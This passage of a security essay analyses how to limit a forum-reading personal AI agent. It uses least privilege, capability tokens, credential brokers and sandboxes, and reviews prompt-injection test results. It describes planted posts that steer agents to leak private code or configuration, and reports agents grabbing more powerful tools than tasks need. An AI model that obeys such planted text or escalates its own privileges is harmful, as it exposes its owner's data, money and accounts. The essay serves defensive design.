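The limits need to come from software outside the model, since models often use more power than a task requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave agents a choice between ordinary tools and more powerful ones. In one of its 544 scenarios, the agent has to record an employee's new manager. It can do this through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the database, which skips the usual checks. According to Parkinson and colleagues' summary, six of the 11 models chose more powerful tools than necessary in more than 30% of cases.

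Agents did this more often after an ordinary tool temporarily failed. The agent that booked the pilates class responded to obstacles in a similar way. Agents also seem to grant too much access when they delegate. *From Procedures to Permissions* cites a second benchmark in which models tended to give sub-agents more workspace access than they needed.

### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege, which lets an agent's permissions grow and shrink during a task. The owner sets a small baseline of access that the agent always has, and an envelope, which is the most it can obtain without a change of policy. A ceiling rules out dangerous combinations of permissions. For anything between the baseline and the envelope, the agent takes out a temporary lease, which draws on a budget that refills over time.

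A separate program, the issuer, keeps the accounts and hands out short-lived credentials. It charges by the minute:

cost per minute = *s* × the sum of (*h* × *w*) over everything the agent has leased

Here *w* is the power of a permission. The paper suggests 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or deciding who may do what. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent keeps asking for more. The multiplier *s* is 1/(1 − *φ*), where *φ* is the fraction of a forbidden combination that the session already contains. If the ceiling forbids three properties together, *s* is 1.5 when the session contains one of them and 3 when it contains two. The issuer always refuses to add the third.

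In the paper's example, an agent has read public issues on GitHub, which count as untrusted input. Reading the code then costs 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository would add a second property, the ability to affect the outside world, so reading and writing together would cost (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. An agent that considers these prices would read the code first and lease write access only when it has a fix.

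The example also includes an attack in which a planted instruction tells the agent to collect the owner's private code and publish it. The agent obtains read access to eight private repositories before the budget stops it, but the issuer refuses every attempt to publish. It still refuses after the agent's access to the private code has ended, because the code is still in the model's context. The numbers come from a simulation whose parameters Parkinson and colleagues chose for illustration, so they show how the rules work but don't measure how well the rules would protect anyone.

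This memory of earlier access matters for Ruth because her scheduled check runs in her main session. If that session contained both her private notes and strangers' posts, an issuer with this ceiling would stop the agent from posting until it discarded the whole context, even if it no longer had access to the notes.

The budget has two serious limitations. The issuer can only count access that it handed out, but Ruth's agent can use the command line to find other credentials on her laptop. The budget also limits how long an agent holds access, but a leak can take seconds. The ceiling therefore has to provide most of the protection against irreversible harm.

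It was also unclear whether agents would respond to cost ratings. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea on eight models, using the same 544 scenarios. They added a note to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 8/10", but enforced nothing. The notes reduced the premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant notes in the same format did not reduce it.

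On most models, however, the notes mainly delayed the problem. The agents tried each ordinary tool once, hit a temporary error, and then used a powerful one. Combining the notes with an instruction to prefer low privilege worked better, and in the best case raised the share of tasks finished without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. That is a large gain from a few words of text, but almost half the tasks were still either unfinished or finished with more power than necessary.

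### Harmless permissions that combine

Ruth's permissions can each look reasonable but be dangerous together. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that least privilege is insufficient for this reason. For example, an agent may be unable to read payroll records but able to approve someone else's request to read them. Reviewing its permissions one by one would miss this risk.

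Parisel proposes also considering "least autonomy", which means asking what an agent could bring about together with every other agent it can influence. In this model, one agent may influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The company decides how serious the combined reach must be before it counts.

Parisel wrote for companies that run several agents, but the idea also applies well to a forum. Anyone who posts on Moltbook can write something that Ruth's agent reads, so a stranger's agent with only a forum account has a possible route to her mail and wallet. This doesn't show that her agent would obey the stranger's instructions. Unlike a company that controls the permissions of all its agents, Ruth can change only her own agent's permissions.

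Permissions also combine within a single agent. Surapani and colleagues note that an assistant with access to a calendar, location, mail and contacts can infer relationships that none of them reveals alone. In Ruth's case, a meeting at a client's office and a new code repository the next day might together reveal the unannounced product. Limits on individual tools wouldn't prevent this, because the agent would be allowed to read both.

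*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) identifies the same problem as Parisel but proposes a different solution. It keeps ordinary permissions and adds a check that can block an action because of the state of the whole task, for instance when the evidence that justified the action is out of date. Both proposals require somebody to specify the harmful combinations in advance, which is a lot to expect of a freelance programmer.

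### The argument for limiting a forum agent

For an agent that visits a forum, there is a simpler rule that doesn't require predicting tasks or listing every bad combination:

1. The agent reads text from strangers.
2. Such text can sometimes steer it.
3. A steered agent can use every privilege it holds.
4. So the privileges it holds while reading should be ones the owner could bear a stranger using.

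The first premise is true of any agent that reads a forum. The third is true because the gateway carries out a tool call the same way whatever text led the model to make it. An approval gate or an automated reviewer can weaken this premise by stopping some calls.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated judgment that a forum visit isn't worth even a small chance of an unbearable loss. An owner with an empty mailbox and a spare laptop has little to lose, so they could reasonably ignore the argument.

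"While reading" has to include the rest of the session, because the posts stay in the agent's context. It may also have to include later sessions, since Zhang and colleagues found that agents can carry what they read into long-term memory.

Willison's "lethal trifecta", from June 2025, is a version of this argument for data theft. Removing any one of its three elements (private data, untrusted content and external communication) blocks that kind of leak. Parkinson and colleagues stress that the danger comes from what the agent holds in combination, so checking each tool call separately can miss it.

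Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, turns this into a limit. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of the following: untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The last item is broader than Willison's, so the rule, like Irregular's version, covers more than theft. A forum visit always involves untrusted input, and an agent that posts can communicate externally. Such an agent already has two of the three, so it should have no sensitive data during the visit.

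The argument from what an owner could bear is stricter than the Rule of Two in one respect. The Rule of Two, as Parkinson and colleagues use it, lets an agent without private data read strangers' posts and make payments. Ruth might not want a stranger to control her wallet, even if the stranger learned nothing about her.

Applied to her four situations, the argument gives uneven protection:

- **A post that asks for a private file.** If the agent can't open the file during the visit or afterwards in that session, it has nothing to publish.
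- **A leak of the forum's database.** The outsider gets a key that works only on Moltbook, and the agent can't have put secrets in its messages if it never had access to them there.
- **A skill with hostile code.** The limits help if the agent installs the skill during the visit. They do nothing if Ruth likes the sound of it and installs it herself the next day with full access to her laptop.
- **Deleted receipts.** No stranger is involved, so the argument doesn't apply. Only limits on the mail task itself would help.

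### How often strangers' text steers an agent

The second premise is the one AI companies are trying hardest to make false. The strongest evidence for their progress is an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from the testing company Trajectory Labs and reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in the versions available on 17 July 2026.

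Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios with a planted instruction, did not share them with Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data, financial fraud or stealing login details. Of the four modes, only auto mode and Auto-review use an automated check of the agent's actions.

| Agent and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
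|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Full Access | 19.03% |

If the 0.09% average covers the same three Claude models, it corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts. This very low rate is probably the more relevant figure for Ruth, because auto mode is part of Anthropic's own products and OpenClaw is a different program.

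The true success rate could be above zero. Ten runs of one scenario repeat the same attack, and if we count only the 72 scenarios, zero successes is still compatible with about 4% of new attacks of this kind working (at 95% confidence). The testers had also optimized the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, while a real attacker could optimize theirs against the current one. The comparison with OpenAI is probably out of date, since Anthropic notes that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before. The test didn't include either company's own browser safeguards.

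An Anthropic employee joked that the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison replied that he would love to believe it. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack that the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported later that month. It beat auto mode about 80% of the time, though a test weeks earlier had recorded no successful attacks.

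Other results from the second half of 2026 are also low but above zero. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that planted instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time in OpenAI's own tests. In October, OpenAI reported that its successor, GPT-6 Sol, resisted 97.13% of planted instructions, a failure rate of 2.87% (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). PromptArmor, which sells protection against such attacks, reports in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks have worked on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

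Fixed tests may also understate what a determined attacker can do. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which found a successful attack against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. A model that resists people well may do much worse against another model that can keep trying.

These tests may also miss attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. Vaughan (2026), in *Agent Data Injection*, discusses research on such attacks by Choi and colleagues. Defenses had reduced the success rate of planted instructions to between 0% and 0.7% in the agents concerned, but false data remained a realistic threat. A forum is full of claims about which software is safe or which address to use, and an agent can act on a false one without disobeying its owner.

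I think the second premise survives, though "sometimes" now means "rarely" for the best models facing ordinary attacks.

### From one attempt to a year

A small chance per attempt can still add up, because a forum agent reads so much. Suppose that Ruth's agent sees ten hostile posts a day and each has a 0.09% chance of success. Over a year it sees 3,650. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

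1 − (1 − 0.0009)^3650 ≈ 96%.

The chance passes 50% after about 11 weeks. Ten hostile posts a day isn't unrealistic. Zhang, Mei and colleagues measured a rate of roughly 3% in Moltbook's first days. At that rate, an agent would see ten by reading about 300 posts and comments a day, or about six on each half-hourly visit. Most of the hostile posts they counted were probably much cruder than the attacks in Trajectory Labs' test, so 0.09% may be too high for a typical one.

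The assumption of independence is also doubtful. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on an older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the last two rates would have been about 38% and 99%. Some attacks or targets must therefore have been consistently harder than others, so repeating a failed attempt helped less than the simple formula predicts.

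Copying probably has a similar effect on a forum. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times over. In the extreme case, all 3,650 posts are copies of one attack that either always works on Ruth's agent or never does, and her risk for the year is only 0.09%. Her actual risk is presumably between 0.09% and 96%, if the average rate is right.

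But dependence makes things worse in other ways. A post that works on Ruth's agent will probably work on thousands of others that use the same model, so its author has good reason to post it again. The average rate also changes as attackers adapt and companies release new models. An owner could go for months without trouble and then be vulnerable to every copy of a new attack on the same day.

For Ruth's yearly risk to stay below 1% with ten independent attempts a day, the success rate would have to be no higher than about one in 363,000. Establishing this by testing would take around 1.1 million independent attempts without a success, and none of the tests above comes close. Willison makes a similar point about an email assistant that survived 6,000 public attempts to extract its secrets. He takes the result as a sign of real progress, but still advises against deploying an agent where a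 successful injection could do irreversible damage.

### What tight limits cost

The main objection to least privilege is that a personal agent is useful because it has broad access. If Ruth has to approve every new permission, she might as well do the work herself, or she will grant the agent full access to stop the requests.

The evidence partly supports the objection. At the main settings in Noyan's experiment, between 11% and 21% of tasks lost a permission they needed. Telling the model its limits, instead of enforcing them, can also hinder permitted work. *SudoBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect rules about who may do what, concludes that developers need to reduce models' failures on requests that the rules allow. Elastic least privilege can also hinder work, because its memory of earlier access would block a programmer from moving private code into a public repository unless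 the owner approves an exception.

Safeguards don't always reduce an agent's task success by much. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes a safeguard for groups of agents that pass work to each other. No attack succeeded in one benchmark, and in another the agents' task success was 3.2 percentage points lower than with safeguards on each agent separately. Benchmark tasks are well defined, so the drop would probably be larger for an owner who makes vaguer requests.

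I think the objection is weak for the forum. Least privilege restricts the agent's access only while strangers' posts are in its context. For the rest of the day, it can have Ruth's calendar and her clients' code in sessions that have never contained a post. But the agent can't act on a post immediately for her. If it finds a skill that turns newsletters into podcasts, or a way to control a phone, it has to tell her and wait. This takes some of her time, but such posts are also the most likely to lead to a hostile download.

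Ruth would also lose discussions that draw on her work. An agent that can't see her projects has less to contribute to a thread about debugging, and its posts will be more generic. This is probably a small loss, since most comments on Moltbook have little to do with the post above them.

The objection is much stronger for mail. Anyone can write to Ruth, so her inbox is also full of strangers' text, and sorting it requires access to private data. Taken strictly, the argument would prohibit an agent from reading her mail and sending replies, which is one of the main reasons people want a personal agent. She can keep most of the benefit if the agent drafts replies and she sends them herself. But an owner who gets 200 messages a day may decide that automatic replies are worth the risk. The same risk is harder to justify for a forum visit, which doesn't require access to her mail.

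## Credentials and capability tokens

If Ruth wants GitHub to let her agent read only one client's repository, she has to put that limit into the agent's credential. GitHub receives only a request and a credential, so if the credential covers every repository Ruth can open, GitHub will answer a request for any of them, including a request the agent makes because of a post on Moltbook.

### What each kind of credential gives away

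Some safeguards stop a thief from copying an agent's credential and using it from elsewhere, but they don't stop the agent from keeping the credential secret and using it for something a stranger's text suggested.

| Credential | What a thief can do | What a misled agent can do | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password or logged-in browser | Nearly everything Ruth can, sometimes including locking her out | The same | Until she changes the password and ends open sessions |
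| Broad API key | Everything the key covers, often a whole account | The same | Until she revokes it, since many keys never expire |
| OAuth token with scopes | The approved kinds of action, on any item | The same | Often about an hour, but a refresh token can extend this for months |
| Token bound to one client | Nothing, without that client's private key | Everything the token permits | As long as the token is valid |
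| Capability token | Only the actions it names, on the items it names | The same | Until the deadline in the token, which can be minutes away |

Giving an agent its owner's password or logged-in browser is the worst choice, because the service can't distinguish the agent from its owner. The agent can open account settings and payment details even if its job is to read one newsletter.

An API key is a little better, since Ruth can usually revoke it without changing her password. But *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls static API keys an "antipattern" for agents because they usually last a long time, are hard to replace and work for anyone who has a copy. The document is a draft of best practices for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

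OAuth is the standard behind the screens where an app requests access to a mailbox or calendar. Ruth logs in at the service and approves a list of scopes, such as "read mail". The service then issues an access token to the app, which never receives her password. The access token soon expires, but the app often also gets a refresh token that it can use to get new ones, so a thief who steals both has long-term access.

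Scopes are also coarse. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that a scope covers a kind of action, such as "transfer money", but not its details, such as "$100 to Bob". A $500 limit per transfer doesn't fix this, because an agent that should pay $100 could still pay $499.

Binding a token to one client, the program that makes the requests, protects against token theft. In a widely used method called DPoP, the client holds a private key and signs a short proof for every request. The proof includes the time, the web address and a fingerprint of the token. The service rejects the token without this proof, so a copied token is useless by itself. However, binding does not prevent misuse by a misled agent, because the agent's own software still signs its requests.

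### Narrowing a token with macaroons

A capability token can specify the repository, the action and the deadline. One well-known design is the macaroon, developed for cloud services in *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014). Anyone who holds a macaroon can attenuate it, which means making a weaker one from it, without contacting the service. Nobody can turn the weaker macaroon back into the original.

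Macaroons use HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a piece of text into a short signature. Anyone with the key can compute the signature, but recovering the key from the signature isn't feasible.

Suppose a code-hosting service accepts macaroons and Ruth wants her agent to read a repository called invoice-app for one hour, starting at 14:00.

1. The service chooses a secret key *K*, which it keeps, and an identifier, "ruth-17". It computes *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, "ruth-17") and gives Ruth the identifier and *s*₀. This token opens all her repositories.
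2. A program that Ruth trusts adds a restriction and signs it, using the previous signature as the key: *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "repository = invoice-app").
3. It adds a second restriction: *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "operation = read").
4. It adds a deadline: *s*₃ = HMAC(*s*₂, "time < 15:00 today").
5. The agent gets the identifier, the three restrictions and *s*₃. It doesn't get *s*₀, *s*₁ or *s*₂.
6. When the agent makes a request, the service looks up *K*, recomputes the chain from the start and compares the result with *s*₃. If they match, it checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

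If a post persuades the agent to try to remove the deadline, the agent will have to present *s*₂, which it has never seen and can't compute from *s*₃. If the agent instead deletes "operation = read" from the middle, the service will compute a different final signature and reject the token.

The agent can add restrictions because it has *s*₃ and can use it as the next key. For example, it could limit a helper agent to one folder. Adding "operation = write" would produce a valid signature but grant no new power, since a request would then have to be both a read and a write.

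All this depends on keeping the broad token away from the agent. Ruth's program needs *s*₀ to make tomorrow's token, and if it keeps *s*₀ in a file that the agent can open, the agent can use *s*₀ directly.

A macaroon can also include what Birgisson and colleagues call a third-party caveat, which makes the token valid only together with a fresh proof from a named service. For example, a token for deleting a repository could require proof that Ruth had just approved the deletion on her phone. A third-party caveat can also require proof that she hasn't revoked the token, which lets her cancel it early.

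A macaroon is still a bearer token, so anyone who steals a copy can use it within its restrictions. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a macaroon that works only from one network address. That restriction would stop an outsider who found the token in a leaked database, but not a hostile skill on Ruth's laptop, which would send its requests from the permitted address.

### Biscuit and public keys

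A service needs the secret key *K* to check a macaroon, and anyone with *K* can also create one. This is awkward if several companies have to accept the same token, because each could forge tokens that the others would accept.

Biscuit avoids this by using public-key signatures. The issuer signs a token with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it but can't create a new one. The token is a list of blocks that only grows. According to Biscuit's specification, each added restriction uses a throwaway key pair:

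1. The issuer signs the first block along with a new public key, and includes the matching private key in the token.
2. To restrict the token, the holder uses that private key to sign a new block and another new public key.
3. The holder deletes the old private key and passes on the new one, so the next holder can add blocks but can't replace earlier ones.

A holder can also seal the token to prevent further additions.

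The two designs also express restrictions differently. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) says a macaroon restriction is "basically a byte array", so every service has to invent its own format and tests. Biscuit instead includes a small logic language for writing rules about roles, resources and times. The project is still active, and Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Biscuit* lists changes to its code up to 23 November 2026.

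Choosing Biscuit makes little difference for one agent and one code host. Biscuit has an advantage when a token passes through several agents or companies that each have to verify it.

Neither design is common among the services that people connect to personal agents. Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard as the first reason not to use macaroons, and describes the library that comes closest to being a standard as quirky and not widely liked. But Madden shows how to combine macaroons with OAuth. The restrictions use OAuth's existing fields for scopes and expiry, and the service applies whichever expiry time is earlier. A company could therefore add attenuation without replacing its login system.

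### What Ruth's services accept

Some mainstream services do offer narrow credentials, although the owner usually has to get each one from the service and can't attenuate it herself.

| Service | A narrow credential it offers | What remains too broad |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | A fine-grained token for chosen repositories, with separate read and write permissions | Everything in a chosen repository that the permission covers |
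| Gmail | Access to senders, subjects and labels without message text | Covers the whole mailbox; permission to write drafts also allows sending |
| Outlook | Permission to read mail and write drafts, but not send | Covers the whole mailbox and also allows deletion |
| Google Calendar | Access only to the times when the owner is busy | Little, if that is all the job needs |
| Moltbook | One API key per agent | The same key covers reading and posting |

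GitHub comes closest to the macaroon example. An app that Ruth installs there can get a read-only token that covers one repository and expires after an hour. But GitHub has to issue the token, so the app needs a stronger credential to request it.

Gmail's permissions are a poor fit for an agent that drafts replies for Ruth to send. Any permission that lets the agent create drafts through Google's API also lets it send them, so preventing it from sending requires another control. Outlook has separate permissions for drafting and sending.

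These options help only if the software requests them. A skill that connects to Gmail may request full access because that is easier for its developer, and Ruth will see one permission screen with an approve button.

### Where the standards stand

No finished standard specifies how an owner or a service should authorize an AI agent. The IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who work for companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta, mostly explains how to combine existing standards. It recommends short-lived credentials and requires each one to have an expiry time. By September 2026, WIMSE, an IETF working group on the identity of software programs, had adopted the draft, and a version under the group's name had replaced the original.

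The draft doesn't cover how to translate a task into permissions, which is the hardest part of Ruth's problem. It assumes that someone does this before the agent asks for access. The draft also received mixed reviews. At a June meeting, Yaron Sheffer supported the work but compared the draft to a "shopping list of standards" and asked how its parts fit together, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026).

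People are struggling to keep up with new proposals. IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) describe a search by George Fletcher, with Claude's help, that found 32 drafts on agents and delegation published over six months. Seven were about how to delegate. Bjorn Hjelm said the group was considering solutions before agreeing on the problem. Kasselman expected some short-term fixes to existing OAuth systems but thought replacing infrastructure could take nearly a decade.

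A separate IETF meeting considered protocols for communication between agents. The *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* report strong support for creating a working group but not for its proposed scope.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February, it published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which asked for comments on a possible demonstration of how existing standards apply to agents. NIST received over 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a 10 November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The listing still describes the demonstration as planned.

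### The confused deputy

Even with a perfect token format, an agent that holds several tokens can use the wrong one. An older computing problem helps explain why.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler had permission to write in a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. The same folder held the company's billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

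The compiler was a deputy with authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it. It had no way to specify which authority to use for a given file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained 14 logical "ands" and "ors".

Hardy's solution was to have the user give the compiler a capability instead of a file name. The capability would both identify the output file and grant permission to write to it. The compiler would hold a separate capability for its statistics. A user without a capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler's output there, even if they knew the file's name.

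Ruth's agent is also a deputy. It has her authority but reads requests from people who have none. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a variant of this problem, in which the agent uses its owner's authority to follow instructions in a stranger's text.

Capabilities solve only part of the problem. In Hardy's compiler, fixed code would use one capability for statistics and the other for debugging output. In an agent, the model reads Ruth's instructions and strangers' posts as one sequence of text, then chooses both the action and the token. If it holds tokens for her mail and for Moltbook, a post can cause it to read her mail and publish the contents on Moltbook, and both services will receive valid requests.

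The most reliable remedy is to leave the mail token out of the session. Surapani and colleagues propose a more flexible remedy: before each tool call, check whether the text that prompted it came from someone authorized to request it. This requires tracking the source of text after the model has mixed it with other text, which is much harder than checking a signature.

Hardy also warned that adding capabilities to a system with older forms of access sometimes combined the disadvantages of both. Ruth's laptop has a similar problem. She could give the agent a token for one repository, but as long as it can run commands under her user account, it can look for the SSH key that opens all her repositories.

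### How much harm narrow tokens prevent

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured what happens after a model has chosen a harmful action. Ordinary tests run the model again for each safeguard, so one safeguard may look better only because the model didn't choose the harmful action in that run. Hagverdiyev instead recorded each request once and sent it unchanged to services with four kinds of authorization: a broad token, a token limited to certain actions and items, a limited token bound to one client, and a limited token with a separate program that checks the rules.

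The test covered 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. Five small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each read a planted instruction and chose what to do next, ten times per scenario. Of their 6,374 valid decisions, 2,054 went beyond the task. Of these harmful requests, 1,649 succeeded with the broad token and none succeeded with any of the three limited tokens.

A token that permits only reading should always stop a deletion, so the zero mostly confirms that the services worked correctly, as Hagverdiyev acknowledges. The broad token's results varied by model, from 8.9% of decisions for Qwen3 4B to 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Ruth's agent probably uses a much stronger model that goes wrong less often. But the service rejects a forbidden request whichever model made it, so the zero should carry over to her agent.

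The limits also caused little trouble in this test and blocked no permitted requests. After a refusal, the models continued safely in 54% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and token, although "safely" could mean doing nothing. A smaller test in AgentDojo, a public test environment for agents, did measure task completion. Under attack, the model completed its task in 5 of 24 runs with broad access and 6 of 24 with limited access, while successful attacks fell from 11 to none. Because the model was so weak at these tasks, the results are little evidence of how much the limits would hinder a capable agent.

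The limited tokens couldn't block a harmful action if they permitted that type of action. In one of Hagverdiyev's pilot runs, the agent paid a legitimate bill twice. Ruth's deleted receipts are a similar case.

### Fitting the token to the request

Hagverdiyev wrote the permissions for each task by hand. An owner would need software to write them, and the evidence on how well software does this is less encouraging.

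In Noyan's September 2026 evaluation, a small model that predicted permissions removed most of the exposure but too often withheld permissions that tasks needed. Adding a final layer of rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests, removed no further exposure because the model never granted a forbidden combination.

With the predictor switched off, the rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the exposure in three of the six departments, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Almost all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions in the forbidden pair. Checking permission combinations when the agent tries to use them should avoid most of these failures, but Noyan didn't test this.

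Many of the predictor's remaining errors came from permissions that were too coarse. A single permission for reading databases accounted for 25% of the unnecessary grants and 34% of the remaining weighted risk, because it covered both harmless and sensitive data. Better predictions can't separate data that the service puts under one permission. Using an approved list instead of the predictor to decide whether the agent could email outsiders helped more, reducing the share of tasks missing a necessary permission from 21% to 18%. Ruth could keep such a list of clients without machine learning.

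PAuth, proposed by Sharma and colleagues, checks the details of every action against the owner's request. Their example is a request to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account if the balance is over $1,000.

1. The user signs the text of the request, so the agent can't alter it.
2. Each bank uses a language model to translate the text into simple code. Ordinary software then works out from the code which call that bank should expect.
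3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope" that also records where the number came from.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay. Chase checks Citi's signature, calculates 1,200 ÷ 4 = 300 and accepts a payment of exactly $300 to Citi.
5. If the agent tries to pay $301 or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user first.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls and asked the user about them. It let all 100 tasks proceed without a question when they were clearly worded, and 71 when they kept their original wording, which was sometimes vague. The results were the same in OpenClaw as in AgentDojo. Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038 on average, depending on the model and type of task, and each service has to do its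 own translation.

These are strong results for exact requests, but Sharma and colleagues rewrote the vague tasks themselves, and owners are rarely so precise. PAuth also can't predict a value that depends on how a model interprets a text, so it asks the user to approve it. Every forum reply is such a value, so on Moltbook PAuth would ask Ruth to approve every comment. It could still protect her payments, and payment mandates have a similar purpose.

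It also reduces privacy, because the tested version sends the text of every task to every connected service. If Moltbook took part, it would receive Ruth's instructions to her agent about her mail.

### Keeping secrets out of the model's context

However narrow a credential is, the model doesn't need to see it. Kasselman and colleagues say that a language model "MUST NOT" have access to credentials, because an attacker could then manipulate it into revealing them. A credential broker is a separate program that holds the secrets and uses them on the agent's behalf:

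1. Ruth stores her GitHub token with the broker, somewhere the agent can't read.
2. The agent asks the broker to list the open issues in invoice-app. The request contains no token.
3. The broker checks the request against Ruth's rules, adds the token and sends it to GitHub.
4. The broker passes GitHub's answer to the agent, without the token.

If the agent later posts its entire context on Moltbook, the token won't be in it. A broker can also impose limits that the service doesn't offer. It could let the agent create Gmail drafts but block it from sending them, even though Google's token permits both. Because every request passes through the broker, it can keep a log, which would help Ruth find out whether a particular post led to a particular loss.

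Sharma and colleagues suggest a similar program for websites that don't support PAuth, which would hold the OAuth tokens and forward only the calls that match the user's task. In a response to NIST, the company Project Navi proposes putting the agent, the broker and the program that carries out privileged actions in three separate containers, and granting access through temporary leases.

A broker alone doesn't stop misuse. If its rules allow the agent to read any repository, a misled agent can request all of them without the token. However, the attacker can no longer steal the token and use it later. The broker is also an attractive target because it holds all the credentials in one place. It protects very little if it runs under the same user account as an agent with command-line access, because the agent may be able to open the broker's files.

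### A request for a file and a leaked database

In Ruth's first situation, a post asks her agent to reply with its notes or configuration. The notes are ordinary files on her laptop that the agent can read without a credential, so no token format will protect the client's name or the unannounced product. A broker does make leaking the configuration less harmful, because the configuration no longer contains any keys.

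A broker could also let the agent read Moltbook but not post, which would stop this attack. If Ruth wants the agent to post, she has to make sure it can't access the notes while it is on Moltbook.

Suppose the agent posts a macaroon for invoice-app instead, with 40 minutes left. A stranger can copy the repository in seconds, so the token would expire too late to protect the client's code. Limiting it to one repository matters much more, because that protects all the others. Binding the token to a private key held by Ruth's client software would be better still, since the stranger couldn't use it without the key.

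Client binding would have helped even more in the second situation, when the forum's database leaked. Moltbook stored API keys that worked for anyone who had them. If it had bound each agent's token to a private key on the owner's machine, the leaked tokens would have been useless without that key. It could also have stored only a one-way fingerprint of each API key, as well-run sites do with passwords.

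Macaroons might not have done better, because if a forum keeps its secret keys in the database that leaks, an intruder can create unrestricted tokens. A server that only checks Biscuit tokens holds nothing an intruder could use to forge one, but the private key still has to be stored somewhere.

Ruth can't choose how Moltbook stores its keys, so she has to limit the damage a leak there could do. The key Moltbook gave her works nowhere else, and with a broker her agent has no other keys to put in a private message. A leak would still expose her email address. If her other accounts send password resets to that address, an intruder would know where to send a convincing fake message, and her agent reads that mailbox too. A separate address for Moltbook that she doesn't connect to the agent would avoid this.

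## Sandboxes and a separate agent for the forum

Unlike narrow tokens, a sandbox can protect the notes on Ruth's laptop because it limits what the agent can access on the machine, whatever the model outputs.

### What a sandbox enforces

A sandbox can restrict files, processes and network destinations. If Ruth leaves a folder out of the sandbox, a command that tries to open it from inside fails as if the folder didn't exist. Process limits stop a program from interfering with other programs or gaining administrator rights. Network limits determine which servers a program can contact, which matters because an attacker can't use a stolen secret until it leaves the machine.

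Sandboxing on Linux relies largely on namespaces, which give a program its own view of the machine's folders, processes and network. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, warn that a sandbox protects fully only if every relevant action goes through it. One helper program outside the sandbox can undo the protection.

The main kinds of sandbox differ in how much they share with the machine they protect:

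| Boundary | What the agent shares with Ruth's laptop | What an attacker needs to get out |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel, which is the core of the operating system | A flaw in the kernel or container software, or a careless setting |
| Virtual machine | The hardware and the program that runs the virtual machine | A flaw in that program, or a shared folder |
| Separate computer | Usually only the home network | A credential or connection that leads back to the laptop |

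Docker, which makes widely used container software, also offers small virtual machines for agents. It claims an agent that escaped its container would still be inside the virtual machine. Docker has a product to promote, but the reasoning is sound because the container uses the virtual machine's kernel, not the laptop's.

For Ruth, going from no sandbox to a container is probably a bigger improvement than going from a container to a virtual machine. The skills in the ClawHavoc campaign, for example, didn't have to escape from anything, because they already ran with the owner's access. She can easily check what is on a separate computer, but it stops protecting her mail as soon as she logs it in to her mailbox.

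### OpenClaw's three controls

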